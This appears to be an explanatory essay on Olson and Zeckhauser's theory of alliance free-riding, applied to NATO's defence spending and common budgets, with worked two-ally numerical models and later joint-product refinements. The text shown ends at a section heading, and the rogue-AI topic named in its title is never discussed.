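# The Olson–Zeckhauser theory of alliance free-riding, NATO's spending record, and a joint defence against a rogue AI

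## Common defence as a public good, and how NATO pays for it

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries, including the United States and Canada, but most of them European. Twelve countries founded it in Washington on 4 April 1949, when the Soviet Union dominated Central and Eastern Europe and Western Europe was still rebuilding after the Second World War. The members promise to help one another against an armed attack. For most of NATO's history they have argued about who should pay for the armies, ships and missiles needed to keep that promise, and since the 1960s economists have had a theory to explain why.

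The theory comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser. They wanted to explain why NATO's European members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, even though they were much nearer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product (then the usual measure of national income) on defence. Britain spent 7.0%, France 6.7%, and West Germany, with Soviet divisions just across its eastern border, 5.5%. Norway, which shared a land border with the Soviet Union, spent 3.9%. Portugal came closest to the American figure, at 7.7%, but it was fighting to keep Angola. By the totals from the paper's table, the United States earned about 60% of the members' combined income and paid for about 70% of their combined defence budgets.

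The second oddity was that the members kept failing to raise the number of army divisions they had themselves agreed the alliance needed. Some observers attributed both oddities to American virtue and a lack of responsibility among the other members. Olson and Zeckhauser thought one should first check whether each country was simply acting in its own interest.

### Deterrence as a public good

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory rests on the idea of a public good, which comes from public finance. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut out those who have not paid. Bread is neither, because two people cannot eat the same slice and the baker can refuse a customer who does not pay. Olson and Zeckhauser used a slightly looser definition, calling a good collective if it had either property.

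Deterrence, where a possible attacker holds back for fear of the response, comes close to having both properties. Suppose the Soviet government of 1964 leaves West Germany alone because it fears American nuclear retaliation. If the Americans make the same threat on behalf of Belgium, the West Germans are hardly less safe than before, so the protection is almost non-rival.

It is hard to exclude a member that refuses to pay, because the other allies would hurt themselves by doing so. If that member fell to the common enemy, the enemy would grow stronger, and the member knows this. Some countries would be protected even without signing a treaty. Olson and Zeckhauser note that a country with an ally as a buffer between it and the enemy may do best to stay out of the formal alliance.

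Holding ground fits the definition of a public good much less well, because a brigade on Norway's border with Russia cannot hold Poland's border at the same time. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged in a footnote that a given army can protect more people at no loss to the rest, but that defending more land will normally take more troops once fighting starts. They thought this exception was often small. In their example, defending Belgium against a Soviet attack cost almost nothing extra if the alliance was already defending West Germany and France. That view was reasonable in 1966, but it is less so now that the alliance includes Finland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia.

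Cook (2026), in *Pentagon chief urges Europe to take the lead*, reported for the Associated Press that some weeks before a meeting of defence ministers in June 2026, Washington warned the other members that if one of them were attacked, it would hold back some of the ships and planes it had previously made available. According to Kurdistan24's *'Friends Being Honest With Friends'*, the cuts covered about a third of the 150 American F-15 and F-16 fighters available for NATO missions and reportedly one of two aircraft carrier groups, as Washington turned its attention to the Indo-Pacific. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, insisted that the core guarantee of defence was unchanged. He may well be right about the nuclear threat. But conventional forces deter partly by being in the right place, and a carrier group can only be in one ocean, so deterrence is partly rival too.

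A large part of the common defence seems to behave like a public good, but the rest does not. How far the theory applies to NATO depends on the size of each part, which has changed over the decades.

The marginal cost of defence is the cost of one more unit of it, such as another squadron of fighters. The marginal benefit is what that squadron is worth to whoever is deciding. A government that considers only its own country buys defence until the marginal benefit falls to the marginal cost. It ignores what the squadron is worth to its allies, which is why Olson and Zeckhauser expected alliances to buy too little defence.

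A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. The result can still be poor for everyone. The members of an alliance might all prefer that every member spend more, yet none would gain by raising its budget alone.

### Two channels of payment

What a country "pays for NATO" can mean either of two flows of money, one about 300 times as large as the other.

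Nearly all the money is in the members' national military budgets, since the alliance has very few forces of its own and relies on theirs. Each country's parliament sets its budget, and most of the money goes to the country's own soldiers and equipment. NATO counts as defence expenditure whatever a national government pays specifically for the needs of its own armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance as a whole. It doesn't matter where the forces serve, so spending on an American destroyer in the Pacific counts as fully as spending on an American tank in Poland. By this measure the members spent about $1.4 trillion in 2025 (at 2021 prices), and the American share was 60%, according to *How much does the US contribute to NATO?* (2026), an explainer from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. In 2016 the American share was 72%.

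The other flow is common funding, which consists of small budgets that the members pay into jointly, by a formula that mostly follows national income. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put these budgets at about €4.6 billion for 2025 in *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). The money pays for things that serve all the members, such as the headquarters, the command structure, satellite communications and parts of the air defence system. In *NATO’s direct funding arrangements*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compared the common budgets for 2024, just under €3.8 billion, with what the members had spent on their own militaries the year before, and the budgets were equal to about 0.3% of that spending.

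Common funding is growing quickly. Full Fact puts it at around €5.3 billion for 2026, and in July of that year NATO (2026) announced that members had agreed to up to €6.5 billion for 2027. The United States paid 15.9% of these budgets until the end of 2025 and has paid 14.9% since, the same share as Germany.

The United States pays for about 15% of NATO's common budgets and accounts for about 60% of its members' total defence spending. Neither figure supports President Trump's claim at Davos in January 2026 that before he took office his country "was paying for virtually 100% of NATO". When Full Fact asked the White House, a spokeswoman appeared to confirm that he had meant overall defence spending. The 60% figure includes everything the United States spends on its forces in Asia and elsewhere, so it is an upper bound on the American share of spending to defend Europe.

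### What the treaty requires

None of the 14 articles in NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* specifies a sum of money or a percentage. In Article 3, the members undertake, "separately and jointly", to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack", but the treaty doesn't specify how much capacity each of them owes. In 2014, national leaders agreed on a spending target of 2% of GDP, and they have since agreed on a target of 3.5% for core defence by 2035. These are political pledges outside the treaty, although NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) presents defence investment as a way to meet the obligations under Article 3.

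Under Article 5, NATO's members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on them all, and that each will assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". This commitment is looser than its reputation suggests. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* interprets it to mean that allies must assist once there has been an armed attack and the victim requests or consents to help, but that each ally chooses the type and degree of its assistance, which need not involve force. Article 11 also lets members follow their own constitutional processes, which in some countries may require parliament to approve sending troops abroad.

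The article's wording is deliberately loose. When diplomats drafted it in the late 1940s, the Europeans wanted the United States to send its forces automatically if one of them was attacked, but the Americans would not promise anything so specific. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says the Americans also wanted to avoid being pulled into a war by some aggressive European action or having to defend Europe's colonies.

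The members have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the help went to the largest ally, the United States. It included seven NATO radar aircraft, with crews from 13 countries, that patrolled American skies until May 2002.

Olson and Zeckhauser argued that once the treaty is in force, the large powers lose their strongest bargaining weapon, the threat not to defend an ally that will not pay. The treaty has no article for expelling a member, and Article 13 only lets a member leave voluntarily, after a year's notice. But the treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary", which could be very little. A large ally that wanted to punish a low spender could stay in the treaty and send only modest assistance. The common defence is therefore somewhat more excludable than Olson and Zeckhauser supposed, at least on paper.

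Nothing in these articles creates a debt to the United States, though many people believe the allies owe it "dues". At the NATO summit of July 2018, Trump complained that many members "owe us a tremendous amount of money", with debts going back years. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated this false because defence spending is not a payment to the United States or to the alliance. At a rally in 2024, Trump described telling the leader of a large member country that he would not protect it if it was "delinquent". Roll Call's *Fact-checking Trump comments on ‘delinquent’ NATO countries* (2024) made much the same correction, explaining that a country that spends little on its own defence owes nobody money for it.

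The word "delinquent" did not fit the common budgets either, although members do have bills to pay there. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, told PolitiFact in 2018 that no member was in arrears. In the same article, Christopher Preble, a foreign policy analyst, offered a version of the complaint that he thought more accurate: the United States has promised to defend these countries, and the promise costs it more when they spend too little on their own defence. That is a serious argument, but it concerns a risk that the United States carries, which no ally could remove by paying Washington.

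In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, used "dues" in the opposite sense, to mean what the United States itself pays into NATO. He told the other ministers that "our annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other countries met their spending targets (War Department, 2026). CSIS suggests that he may have meant common funding. If so, about €800 million a year is at stake (14.9% of the 2026 budgets), or roughly a thousandth of what the United States spends on its own forces.

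### Three complaints that need different evidence

Hegseth's speech also shows how separate complaints about NATO can be mistaken for one. LBC's *Hegseth rebukes Nato allies with no ‘credible path’ for raising defence spending* reports that he criticised countries with no credible plan for reaching their targets, and that he said some of the alliance's largest economies still seemed to believe in an "era of free-riding". He also said that America could not pay more for Europe's defence than its allies do. These are at least three different complaints, and any of them could be true while the others were false.

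One is that the alliance as a whole spends too little. This under-provision, which Olson and Zeckhauser call suboptimality, means that the members together buy less defence than would be best by their own preferences. It is a separate problem from unfairness. Even if every member spent the same 1% of its GDP, the alliance might still be far too weak. Under-provision is hard to establish because the members' preferences are hard to know. The missing divisions of the 1960s are a hint of it, but Olson and Zeckhauser noted that NATO had declared those divisions necessary "rightly or wrongly", and a declared requirement may be higher than what anyone would willingly pay for.

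Another complaint is that some members pay too small a share. An ally's burden, meaning what it gives up for the common defence, is usually measured as its military spending divided by its GDP, which is easy to look up. Olson and Zeckhauser made the stronger claim, which later writers call the exploitation hypothesis, that larger allies bear a greater share of the cost than they receive of the benefit. Testing this properly would require knowing how much each country gains from the alliance, and no statistical office publishes that. Their theory also implies that the smallest allies bear disproportionately little of the cost, whereas Hegseth was complaining about some of the largest economies.

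The remaining complaint is that some members spend less on defence because their allies spend more. Strictly speaking, only this is free-riding. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model it leads to the unequal shares, but a small budget is not enough to show that a country is free-riding. A government may spend little because it sees little danger or because its voters would rather have hospitals, and it might spend just as little with no allies at all. Denmark's 3.3% in 1964 could reflect free-riding or reasons like these. To show free-riding, researchers need to know what a country would have spent if its allies had spent less. They can't observe that directly, so they have to infer it from how the country's budget changes when its allies' budgets change.

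## The Olson–Zeckhauser model step by step

Working out what a country would have spent without its allies takes a theory of how governments set their defence budgets. Olson and Zeckhauser built theirs on five premises:

1. Each country acts as a single decision-maker and does whatever its government believes to be in the national interest. Quarrels between ministries, arms makers and voters play no part.
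2. Defence is a pure public good, so no ally gets anything from its own forces that the others don't share.
3. A unit of defence costs the same in every country, however many units the country has already bought.
4. Contributions add up, so ten units from one ally and five from another make fifteen. (Some kinds of defence don't work like this. A chain of radars with a hole in it may be of little use.)
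5. Each ally takes the others' spending as given and doesn't ask how they would react to a change in its own.

These are simplifications, and Olson and Zeckhauser relaxed several of them later in the same paper.

### What each ally buys

Olson and Zeckhauser argued mostly with diagrams, but the argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose two countries have incomes of 100 and 50. Each divides its income between defence and private consumption, which here means everything else. They have the same tastes, and each tries to make this sum as large as possible:

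0.9 × ln(private consumption) + 0.1 × ln(total defence)

The logarithm, ln, makes each additional unit worth less than the one before. With these weights, a country on its own spends 10% of its income on defence. At a cost of 1 per unit, the large country therefore buys 10 units and the small one buys 5.

Now the two countries form an alliance, and the small one benefits from the 10 units that the large one has bought. Later writers call the defence an ally receives from other members' spending "spill-in". Olson and Zeckhauser's key step was to treat spill-in as extra income. With an income of 50 and a spill-in of 10, the small ally is in much the same position as a country with an income of 60, which would want 6 units of defence. It already has 10, so it buys none. It would sell the 4 extra units if it could sell a share in deterrence.

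The same reasoning works for any income I and any spill-in S. The ally wants total defence of 0.1 × (I + S) and already has S, so it buys the difference:

q = 0.1 × (I + S) − S = 0.1 I − 0.9 S

If the result is negative, the ally buys nothing. This formula is the ally's reaction function, which gives its spending for each amount the others spend. When the others buy one more unit of defence, the ally cuts its own purchases by 0.9 units. It doesn't cut the full unit because the free defence makes it slightly richer, and it spends a tenth of that gain on defence.

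Suppose both countries enter the alliance still spending what they spent alone, 10 and 5. The large one now gets 5 units free, so it cuts its own spending to 5.5. The small one, now getting 5.5 free, cuts to 0.05. The large one then goes back up to almost 10, and the small one stops spending altogether. Once the large ally spends 10 and the small ally spends nothing, neither wants to change its spending, so this is the Nash equilibrium.

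The small ally has twice the defence it had alone and 5 more to spend on other things, while the large ally has exactly what it had before the alliance.

### Why the total is too small

In this example, the marginal benefit of defence to a country, measured in money, is its private consumption divided by nine times the total defence. In equilibrium it is 90 ÷ 90, or 1, for the large ally, which equals the cost of a unit, so the ally stops buying. For the small ally it is 50 ÷ 90, or about 0.56, which is less than the cost, so it buys none. Neither will buy another unit, even though it would protect both and be worth about 1.56 to them together.

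Each ally weighs only its own marginal benefit, but the best amount of defence for the alliance is where all the members' marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. This amount is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other arrangement would make one member better off without making another worse off. In the example, the marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost of 1 when total defence reaches 15, so the alliance has two thirds of the best amount by its members' own preferences. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that the best amount usually depends on how the members split the cost. Here it is 15 under any split only because both countries have the same simple tastes.

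The two countries also bought 15 units in total before they were allies, but the small one would not want to return to paying 5 while the large one paid 10, because it prefers 10 units for nothing to 15 units for 5. It would pay at most about 2.2 to raise the total from 10 to 15. If it paid 2 and the large ally paid 13, both would be better off than in equilibrium, though the large ally would still be paying 87% of the cost with 67% of the income. Every member can therefore gain from fixing under-provision, even when some would lose from fixing the unequal shares.

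### Why the large ally pays more than its share

The large ally pays the whole cost of defence in equilibrium, although it receives only about 64% of the marginal benefit (1 out of 1.56). This is the most extreme form of the exploitation hypothesis. Olson and Zeckhauser explained the general tendency with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are identical except that Big Atlantis is twice the size. Suppose Big Atlantis pays twice as much for defence, as proportionality would require. Both countries enjoy the same total defence, so another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. But the unit costs both the same, so its cost can't equal its marginal benefit for both. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, and Big Atlantis will end up paying more than its proportional share.

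With the tastes in the example, the small ally contributes only if its income is more than 90% of the large one's. If their incomes are 100 and 95, the large ally buys about 7.6 units of defence and the small one about 2.6, for a total of about 10.3, compared with an optimum of 19.5. The large ally has 51% of the combined income but pays 74% of the cost. Each then has about 92.4 left for private consumption, so the large ally spends all of its extra income on the common defence.

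Olson and Zeckhauser defined the "larger" ally as the one that places the higher absolute value on defence. Other things being equal, that will be the richer country, but a government next to the enemy may value defence more than a richer one far away. A poorer country in a dangerous place can therefore be the one that is exploited. For example, if the country with an income of 50 feels more threatened and gives defence a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1, in equilibrium it buys 7.1 units, or 14% of its income, while its richer ally buys 3.6.

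If every NATO member had shared the tastes in the example, the United States would have been the only one with an army in 1964. West Germany had the second-largest national income, at 16% of the American figure, far below the 90% at which an ally starts to contribute. Yet even Luxembourg spent 1.7% of its income on defence. Different weights don't help much, because West Germany would have contributed only if both countries had wanted to spend more than 84% of their income on defence. No alliance has shown free-riding on this scale, so at least one premise must be badly wrong. In 1966 Olson and Zeckhauser tested a milder prediction, that larger allies spend a larger percentage of their income on defence.

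### Allies with different costs

If the small ally can produce a unit of defence for half what it costs the large one, its income of 50 can buy as much defence as 100 would at the large ally's cost. In equilibrium, each ally then buys about 5.3 units. The large ally spends 5.3 and the small one 2.6, so both now spend the same percentage of their income.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that cost differences would seldom be large enough to do this, because allies differ so much in what they would pay for another unit. They seem to have been right about the United States. In the strict version of the model, West Germany would have spent nothing unless its unit cost was below about 17% of the American one. Between two allies of similar size, though, a modest difference in cost could change who pays. Olson and Zeckhauser also noted that the unit cost of an army rises as a country calls up more of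 its population. A small country may therefore get a good deal of conventional force for the first few per cent of its national income, which keeps its spending above the very low level that constant costs imply.

Differences in allies' production costs cause another problem, which Olson and Zeckhauser took up in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (1967). In the variant where the small ally produces defence more cheaply, the large ally still makes half of the alliance's defence, at twice the small ally's cost per unit. Together they spend 7.9 and get 10.5 units, but the same money would have bought 15.8 units from the small ally. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that an alliance organised like NATO buys too little defence and also makes it in the wrong places.

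This was partly a reply to the economists James Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis, who had found that people acting separately sometimes spend at least as much on such a good as they would under an ideal joint arrangement. In their example, one person's vaccination also protects a neighbour, but the neighbour's vaccination protects only the neighbour. Olson and Zeckhauser answered that in such cases the money goes to the less efficient producer, so people can pay more and be less well protected. A large total budget therefore doesn't prove that an alliance has enough defence.

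As a remedy, Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that allies specialise according to comparative advantage, the principle from trade theory that each country should focus on what it produces relatively cheaply. The United States might provide the missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry, and each would enjoy the spill-in from the others.

When Olson and Zeckhauser presented the paper at a conference, Richard Cooper, an economist then at the State Department, objected that few countries would agree to provide nothing but foot soldiers, however good they were at it. If deterrence failed, the allies would have to choose which territory to defend, and their interests would diverge. Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou of the International Monetary Fund pointed out that France had begun to build its own nuclear deterrent partly because it doubted that the American one would protect it automatically.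 Olson and Zeckhauser then added a passage conceding that a country may have good reason to value self-sufficiency above efficiency. The concession looks wise now that the United States has warned it would hold back some ships and planes in a crisis, because an ally that had specialised in infantry would have no ships of its own to send instead.

### The exception: defence as a superior good

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed an exception to the unequal shares when defence is a superior good, by which they meant a good on which a country spends all of any extra income. Their definition is much stricter than the one economists often use, which covers any good that people buy more of as they get richer. Help from allies counts as extra income, so a country for which defence is superior in the strict sense will not cut its own defence effort when its allies help.

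This is a strong assumption about a country's preferences. If a country spends 10% of its income on defence, a 1% rise in income would have to raise its defence budget by at least 10%. In the two-ally example, the same rise in income raises the defence budget by only 1%.

If defence were a superior good for both allies, they would keep buying 10 and 5 after forming an alliance, and the burden would stay proportional to income. They would still have too little defence. Each would stop buying when another unit was worth 1 to itself, even though that unit would be worth 2 to the pair and cost only 1.

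Olson and Zeckhauser thought defence was likely to be a superior good, or nearly one, in an all-out war or a time of exceptional insecurity. They cited Britain in the Second World War. As the United States mobilised between 1941 and 1944, the allied strength available to Britain grew enormously. A free-rider would have reduced its own effort, but Britain's held steady or even increased.

The case fits the exception, but it is weak evidence on its own. Britain may have kept up its war effort because American help made victory possible, and so made each British division more useful than it had been in 1941. That explanation depends on how the two countries' forces worked together, which the model ignores because it simply adds them up, and it would tell us little about how Britain preferred to spend extra income. Under either explanation, free-riding should decrease as danger rises, and we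 can check this against NATO's budgets since 2014.

### Moving income between allies

If one ally's defence spending is as good as income to the others, it may not matter which ally has the income. Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* that when income moves from one contributor to another, the total amount of the public good and everyone's private consumption stay the same, even if the contributors have different tastes.

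If 2 is transferred from the ally with an income of 100 to the ally with an income of 95, their incomes become 98 and 97. The first ally cuts its defence spending by 2, from 7.6 to 5.6, and the second raises its spending by 2, from 2.6 to 4.6. Total defence is still 10.3, and each ally still has 92.4 for private consumption.

Each contributor buys defence until the marginal benefit falls to 1, at which point its private consumption is nine times total defence. The two contributors' combined income of 195 pays for their private consumption and the defence itself, so it equals 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 times total defence. Total defence is therefore 195 ÷ 19, however the 195 is divided between them.

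The theorem requires that everyone who gains or loses income is already contributing, and that nobody loses more than they were contributing. Warr found that the proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods when everyone contributes to each of them. This limit matters for NATO, which provides both nuclear deterrence and conventional defence.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, showed that a redistribution large enough to change who contributes also changes the total. With the earlier incomes of 100 and 50, the small ally pays nothing. If 10 moves to the small ally, it still pays nothing, and the large one, now with 90, buys only 9 units. Total defence keeps falling as more income moves, until the incomes are about 79 and 71. The small ally then begins to contribute, and the total stays at 7.9 even if the incomes become equal. For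 a given combined income, defence is therefore lowest when the allies are equal or nearly equal. The model also implies that a large ally cannot strengthen the alliance simply by giving income to its small allies.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem in a laboratory by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. Group totals behaved as Warr predicted, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory required. Presumably the errors cancelled, because those who lost income cut their contributions too little and those who gained it added too little. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* raises a theoretical difficulty that is more serious for countries than for individuals. Neutrality depends on contributors ignoring how their contributions affect the relative prices of private goods. If countries take that effect into account,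 the theorem fails even when all of them are identical.

### Threats, first moves and long memories

The model assumes that allies ignore one another's reactions. This seems implausible because an alliance has few members, they talk constantly, and a large one might try to make the others pay by threatening to cut its own forces.

Olson and Zeckhauser replied that such threats are seldom credible. If the United States gave up its defence to punish its allies, and the Soviet Union was as dangerous as American policy assumed, the United States would lose its independence, a loss that would outweigh the savings. They added that a big firm may start a price war because it gains when a rival goes bankrupt, whereas an ally usually loses when another ally leaves.

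Olson and Zeckhauser thought that when allies actually bargain, the small ally would usually have the advantage, for two reasons they credited to the political scientist Klaus Knorr. The large ally values the common force more, so it hurts itself more by withholding its contribution. It also has less to gain from winning, because it can extract at most a small country's contribution, while a small country that wins gets a large addition to its defence.

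The outcome changes if the large ally can move first and commit to a level of spending. If incomes are 100 and 50 and the large ally commits to spending nothing, the small ally buys 5 units of defence. The large ally then has 100 for private consumption and 5 units of defence, which by the formula it prefers to the 90 and 10 it had before. This completely reverses the exploitation, since the small ally now pays for all the defence, but the alliance has half as much defence as before.

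In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, Varian found that parties provide less of a public good when they contribute in turn than when they choose at the same time. He also found that if two parties bid for the right to go first, the one that values the good less will always win. The small ally would therefore go first and commit itself to contributing nothing, which is the same result Olson and Zeckhauser reached.

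A large ally would struggle to make such a commitment credible. A small ally could wait, knowing that the large one would rather buy 10 units than go undefended.

People don't always act as self-interestedly as the theory expects. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which pairs of people contributed either at the same time or in turn. Contributing in turn lowered the total, as predicted. But some second movers punished a small first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest. This led first movers to give more, and the predicted advantage of going first did not appear. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but they can also resent being taken for granted.

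Allies also meet every year, and a standard result in game theory is that repetition can sustain bargains that would fail if the parties met only once. In the deal where the large ally pays 13 and the small one 2, the large ally can threaten to go back to buying 10 permanently if the small one ever fails to pay. Cheating would then save the small ally 2 this year but leave it with less defence in every later year. It will keep the bargain if it values next year's welfare at least about 85% as much as this year's.

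This punishment is mild because the large ally still buys 10 units for its own benefit. The punishment can't enforce a proportional split of 10 and 5, because the small ally prefers the punishment to the deal. Repetition may well raise the total, but it does much less to even out the shares unless the large ally can credibly threaten to leave the small one undefended.

### Why Olson and Zeckhauser distrusted moral appeals

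Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that there was little point in telling small allies they ought to pay more. They argued that small countries contribute little, and large countries a lot, because it is in their national interest. Moral appeals would be inappropriate, because the difference did not come from different morals, and ineffective, because they would not change those interests. They thought American attempts to talk others into "fair" shares would probably divide the alliance and damage American interests in the long run. They preferred to change the incentives, for instance by having the members share the cost of each additional unit of defence.

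Olson and Zeckhauser said explicitly that they were not defending the existing shares as fair. Their model couldn't settle that question because it describes only what countries will do, not what they owe each other.

Their case against moral appeals is weaker than their case about incentives. It assumes that a government cares only about its people's consumption and security, but elsewhere in the paper Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for other motives. They noted that countries which fail to pay their United Nations assessments may lose prestige, and that a small NATO member can gain some cheaply by paying more towards the alliance's shared facilities. If governments value prestige, public criticism can give them a reason to spend more. The premise that defence is a pure public good excludes the prestige a country earns by spending on defence, because that prestige is a private benefit, one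 that only the spending country receives.

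## Private benefits: why small allies spend anything at all

Even a small ally has a reason to keep an army, because a country gets many benefits from its own forces that it does not share with its allies. Those forces bring prestige, and they can hold a colony, put down a revolt, help after an earthquake or guard against a neighbour with whom the rest of the alliance has no quarrel. An article from E-International Relations, an academic website, adds that a country with large arms makers gets something back when it spends more on defence, while a country without them mostly sees the cost. Allies cannot supply any of these benefits, so a government that wants them has to pay for them itself.

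### From a qualification to a model

Olson and Zeckhauser had already noticed such private benefits in 1966. They wrote that when Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, it was pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with NATO, but it may also have been adding to the alliance's strength. They concluded that where private benefits matter, allies will underspend less and share the burden less unequally. They gave the point only a few paragraphs, and maintained that alliances mainly produce public goods.

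Other economists built private benefits into the theory. Van Ypersele de Strihou, who had raised the French deterrent in discussion with Olson and Zeckhauser, published a paper in 1967 that treated military spending as producing several benefits at once. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that some defence is an impure public good, because allies can divide it up and exclude one another from it. Todd Sandler later developed the idea with Richard Cornes and James Murdoch. His survey, *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993), presented two standard models, the pure public good model and the joint-product model.

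In a joint-product model, one purchase yields several kinds of benefit. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, list deterrence, which all the allies share; protection once a war has started, which goes mainly to the places where the troops are; and private benefits, such as those Britain got from its forces in Northern Ireland and the Falklands. They predict that as more of the total benefit becomes available only to allies that pay for it, each ally's burden should match its own benefits more closely and depend less on the size of its economy.

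### The two allies with private benefits

The two-ally example shows how much difference this makes. The incomes are still 100 and 50, but half of the weight that each country gave to total defence now goes to its own forces. Each country tries to make this sum as large as possible:

0.9 × ln(private consumption) + 0.05 × ln(total defence) + 0.05 × ln(own forces)

A country on its own still spends 10% of its income on defence, because its own forces are then the total. In an alliance, a unit that it buys itself adds to both its own forces and total defence, while a unit that its ally buys adds only to total defence, so the two are no longer perfect substitutes.

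In equilibrium, the large ally buys about 8.75 units and the small one about 3.3, or 6.6% of its income. In the original model, the large ally buys 10 units and the small one buys none.

Both allies still free-ride, since each buys less than it would have bought alone (10 units for the large ally and 5 for the small one), but the small ally now cuts its spending by a third instead of stopping. If the large ally bought one more unit, the small one would cut back by only about 0.06 units, compared with 0.9 under the original reaction function. The large ally, with 67% of the income, now pays 73% of the cost. Total defence rises from 10 to about 12 units. The best amount is still 15, so the shortfall shrinks from a third of that amount to a fifth.

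If all of the 0.1 went to each ally's own forces, the allies would buy 10 and 5, exactly in proportion to income. Neither would care what the other bought, so neither would have a reason to free-ride.

Under this formula every ally spends something, because the logarithm of a country's own forces falls without limit as those forces approach zero. For a tiny ally next to a giant, the common defence is already so large that adding to it is worth almost nothing. The tiny ally therefore buys forces only for their private benefits, and with these weights it spends about 5.3% of its income (0.05 ÷ 0.95). In the original model, a country as small as Luxembourg would have no army.

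### Countries with quarrels of their own

Portugal is the clearest case from 1964. It spent 7.7% of its GNP on defence, although it had the second-smallest economy of the 14 members in Olson and Zeckhauser's table and an income per head of $316, about a ninth of the American level. Its heavy spending also weakened the correlation they were testing between size and burden. Portugal's colonial wars can explain this spending far better than the common danger can, since the country was far from the Soviet army.

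Greece and Turkey were also poor and spent heavily. Greece spent 4.2% of national income and Turkey spent 5.8%, slightly more than West Germany. These figures alone prove little about private benefits, because both countries had good reason to fear the common enemy. Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, and Greece bordered communist Bulgaria.

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided better evidence. Most NATO members then cut their defence budgets substantially, but Sandler and Murdoch single out Greece and Turkey as exceptions. Both were building up forces to protect their respective parts of Cyprus, which Turkey had invaded in 1974. If they had been arming only against Moscow, we would expect them to have cut their budgets too.

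The French nuclear force is harder to classify. Sandler and Murdoch treat nuclear weapons as an almost purely public good because a government cannot use them against insurgents or for disaster relief. They also think France would struggle to exclude its neighbours from the protection, since an attack on them would do so much damage to France. This makes it puzzling that France paid for a nuclear deterrent when the Americans already supplied one.

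Olson and Zeckhauser mention the argument for the French deterrent that even a small force may threaten an attacker with greater losses than a small country is worth to it. This matters only to a country that may have to face the attacker alone. France doubted the American guarantee and wanted weapons that a French president could decide to use. This control is a private benefit even when the protection is shared, so a weapon's private value depends on who commands it as well as on what it can do.

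### From massive retaliation to flexible response

If the mix of public and private benefits determines each ally's share of the spending, a change in military strategy that alters the mix should also alter the shares. Sandler and Murdoch argue that this happened in 1967.

In its early years NATO could not match the Soviet Union's conventional forces, so it relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. A 1954 directive, MC 48, allowed this response. The threat was believable because the United States could have destroyed much of the Soviet nuclear arsenal in a first strike. Under this strategy, an additional Belgian brigade made little difference to anyone's safety.

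After it was forced to back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces. As the American advantage shrank, it became harder to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a limited attack. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, under which it would meet an attack with measured force and escalate if necessary.

That made conventional armies more important, and they are less of a public good than missiles because an army spread along a longer border is thinner everywhere. An ally that neglected its own forces might become the weak point that drew an attack. The strategy also needed conventional and nuclear forces together, so a small ally could no longer treat American missiles as a replacement for its own troops.

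Several findings fit this account. Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that larger allies had significantly heavier burdens in every year from 1960 to 1966, but after that only in 1973. They compared each ally's share of NATO's military spending with an estimate of its share of the benefits, and the two were much closer in 1975 than in 1960. According to Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Murdoch and Sandler's work on reaction functions showed that allies responded more positively to one another's spending once flexible response had taken hold.

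The evidence for 1967 as the turning point is weaker. In the studies that Sandler and Murdoch review, Bruce Russett found that the link between size and burden began to weaken markedly in 1961. Jyoti Khanna and Sandler found no significant mismatch between burdens and benefits in 1965, two years before the new strategy. Allies may have adjusted early, since they usually discuss a strategy for years before adopting it. But war also broke out in Angola in 1961, and a poor ally that suddenly spends heavily will weaken the link between size and burden under any strategy.

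Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, agreed that the link had faded to insignificance but explained it differently. He argued that Greece, Turkey and Portugal were increasingly spending for private reasons, and that the other European members were cooperating more. He thought this cooperation came from Europe's growing interdependence in general, because the cooperation had not given the Europeans a credible means of defending themselves. On his account, NATO was still producing a relatively pure public good.

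Sandler and Murdoch agree with Oneal about Portugal and the Aegean but disagree about countries like Belgium and the Netherlands. Sandler and Murdoch think such countries got more private value from their own armies after 1967, while Oneal thinks they had become better at acting together. Either change would bring their burdens closer together, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right from spending figures alone. The timing slightly favours Oneal's explanation, because cooperation and colonial wars can produce a gradual change that starts before 1967.

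### How mistrust can enlarge an alliance's forces

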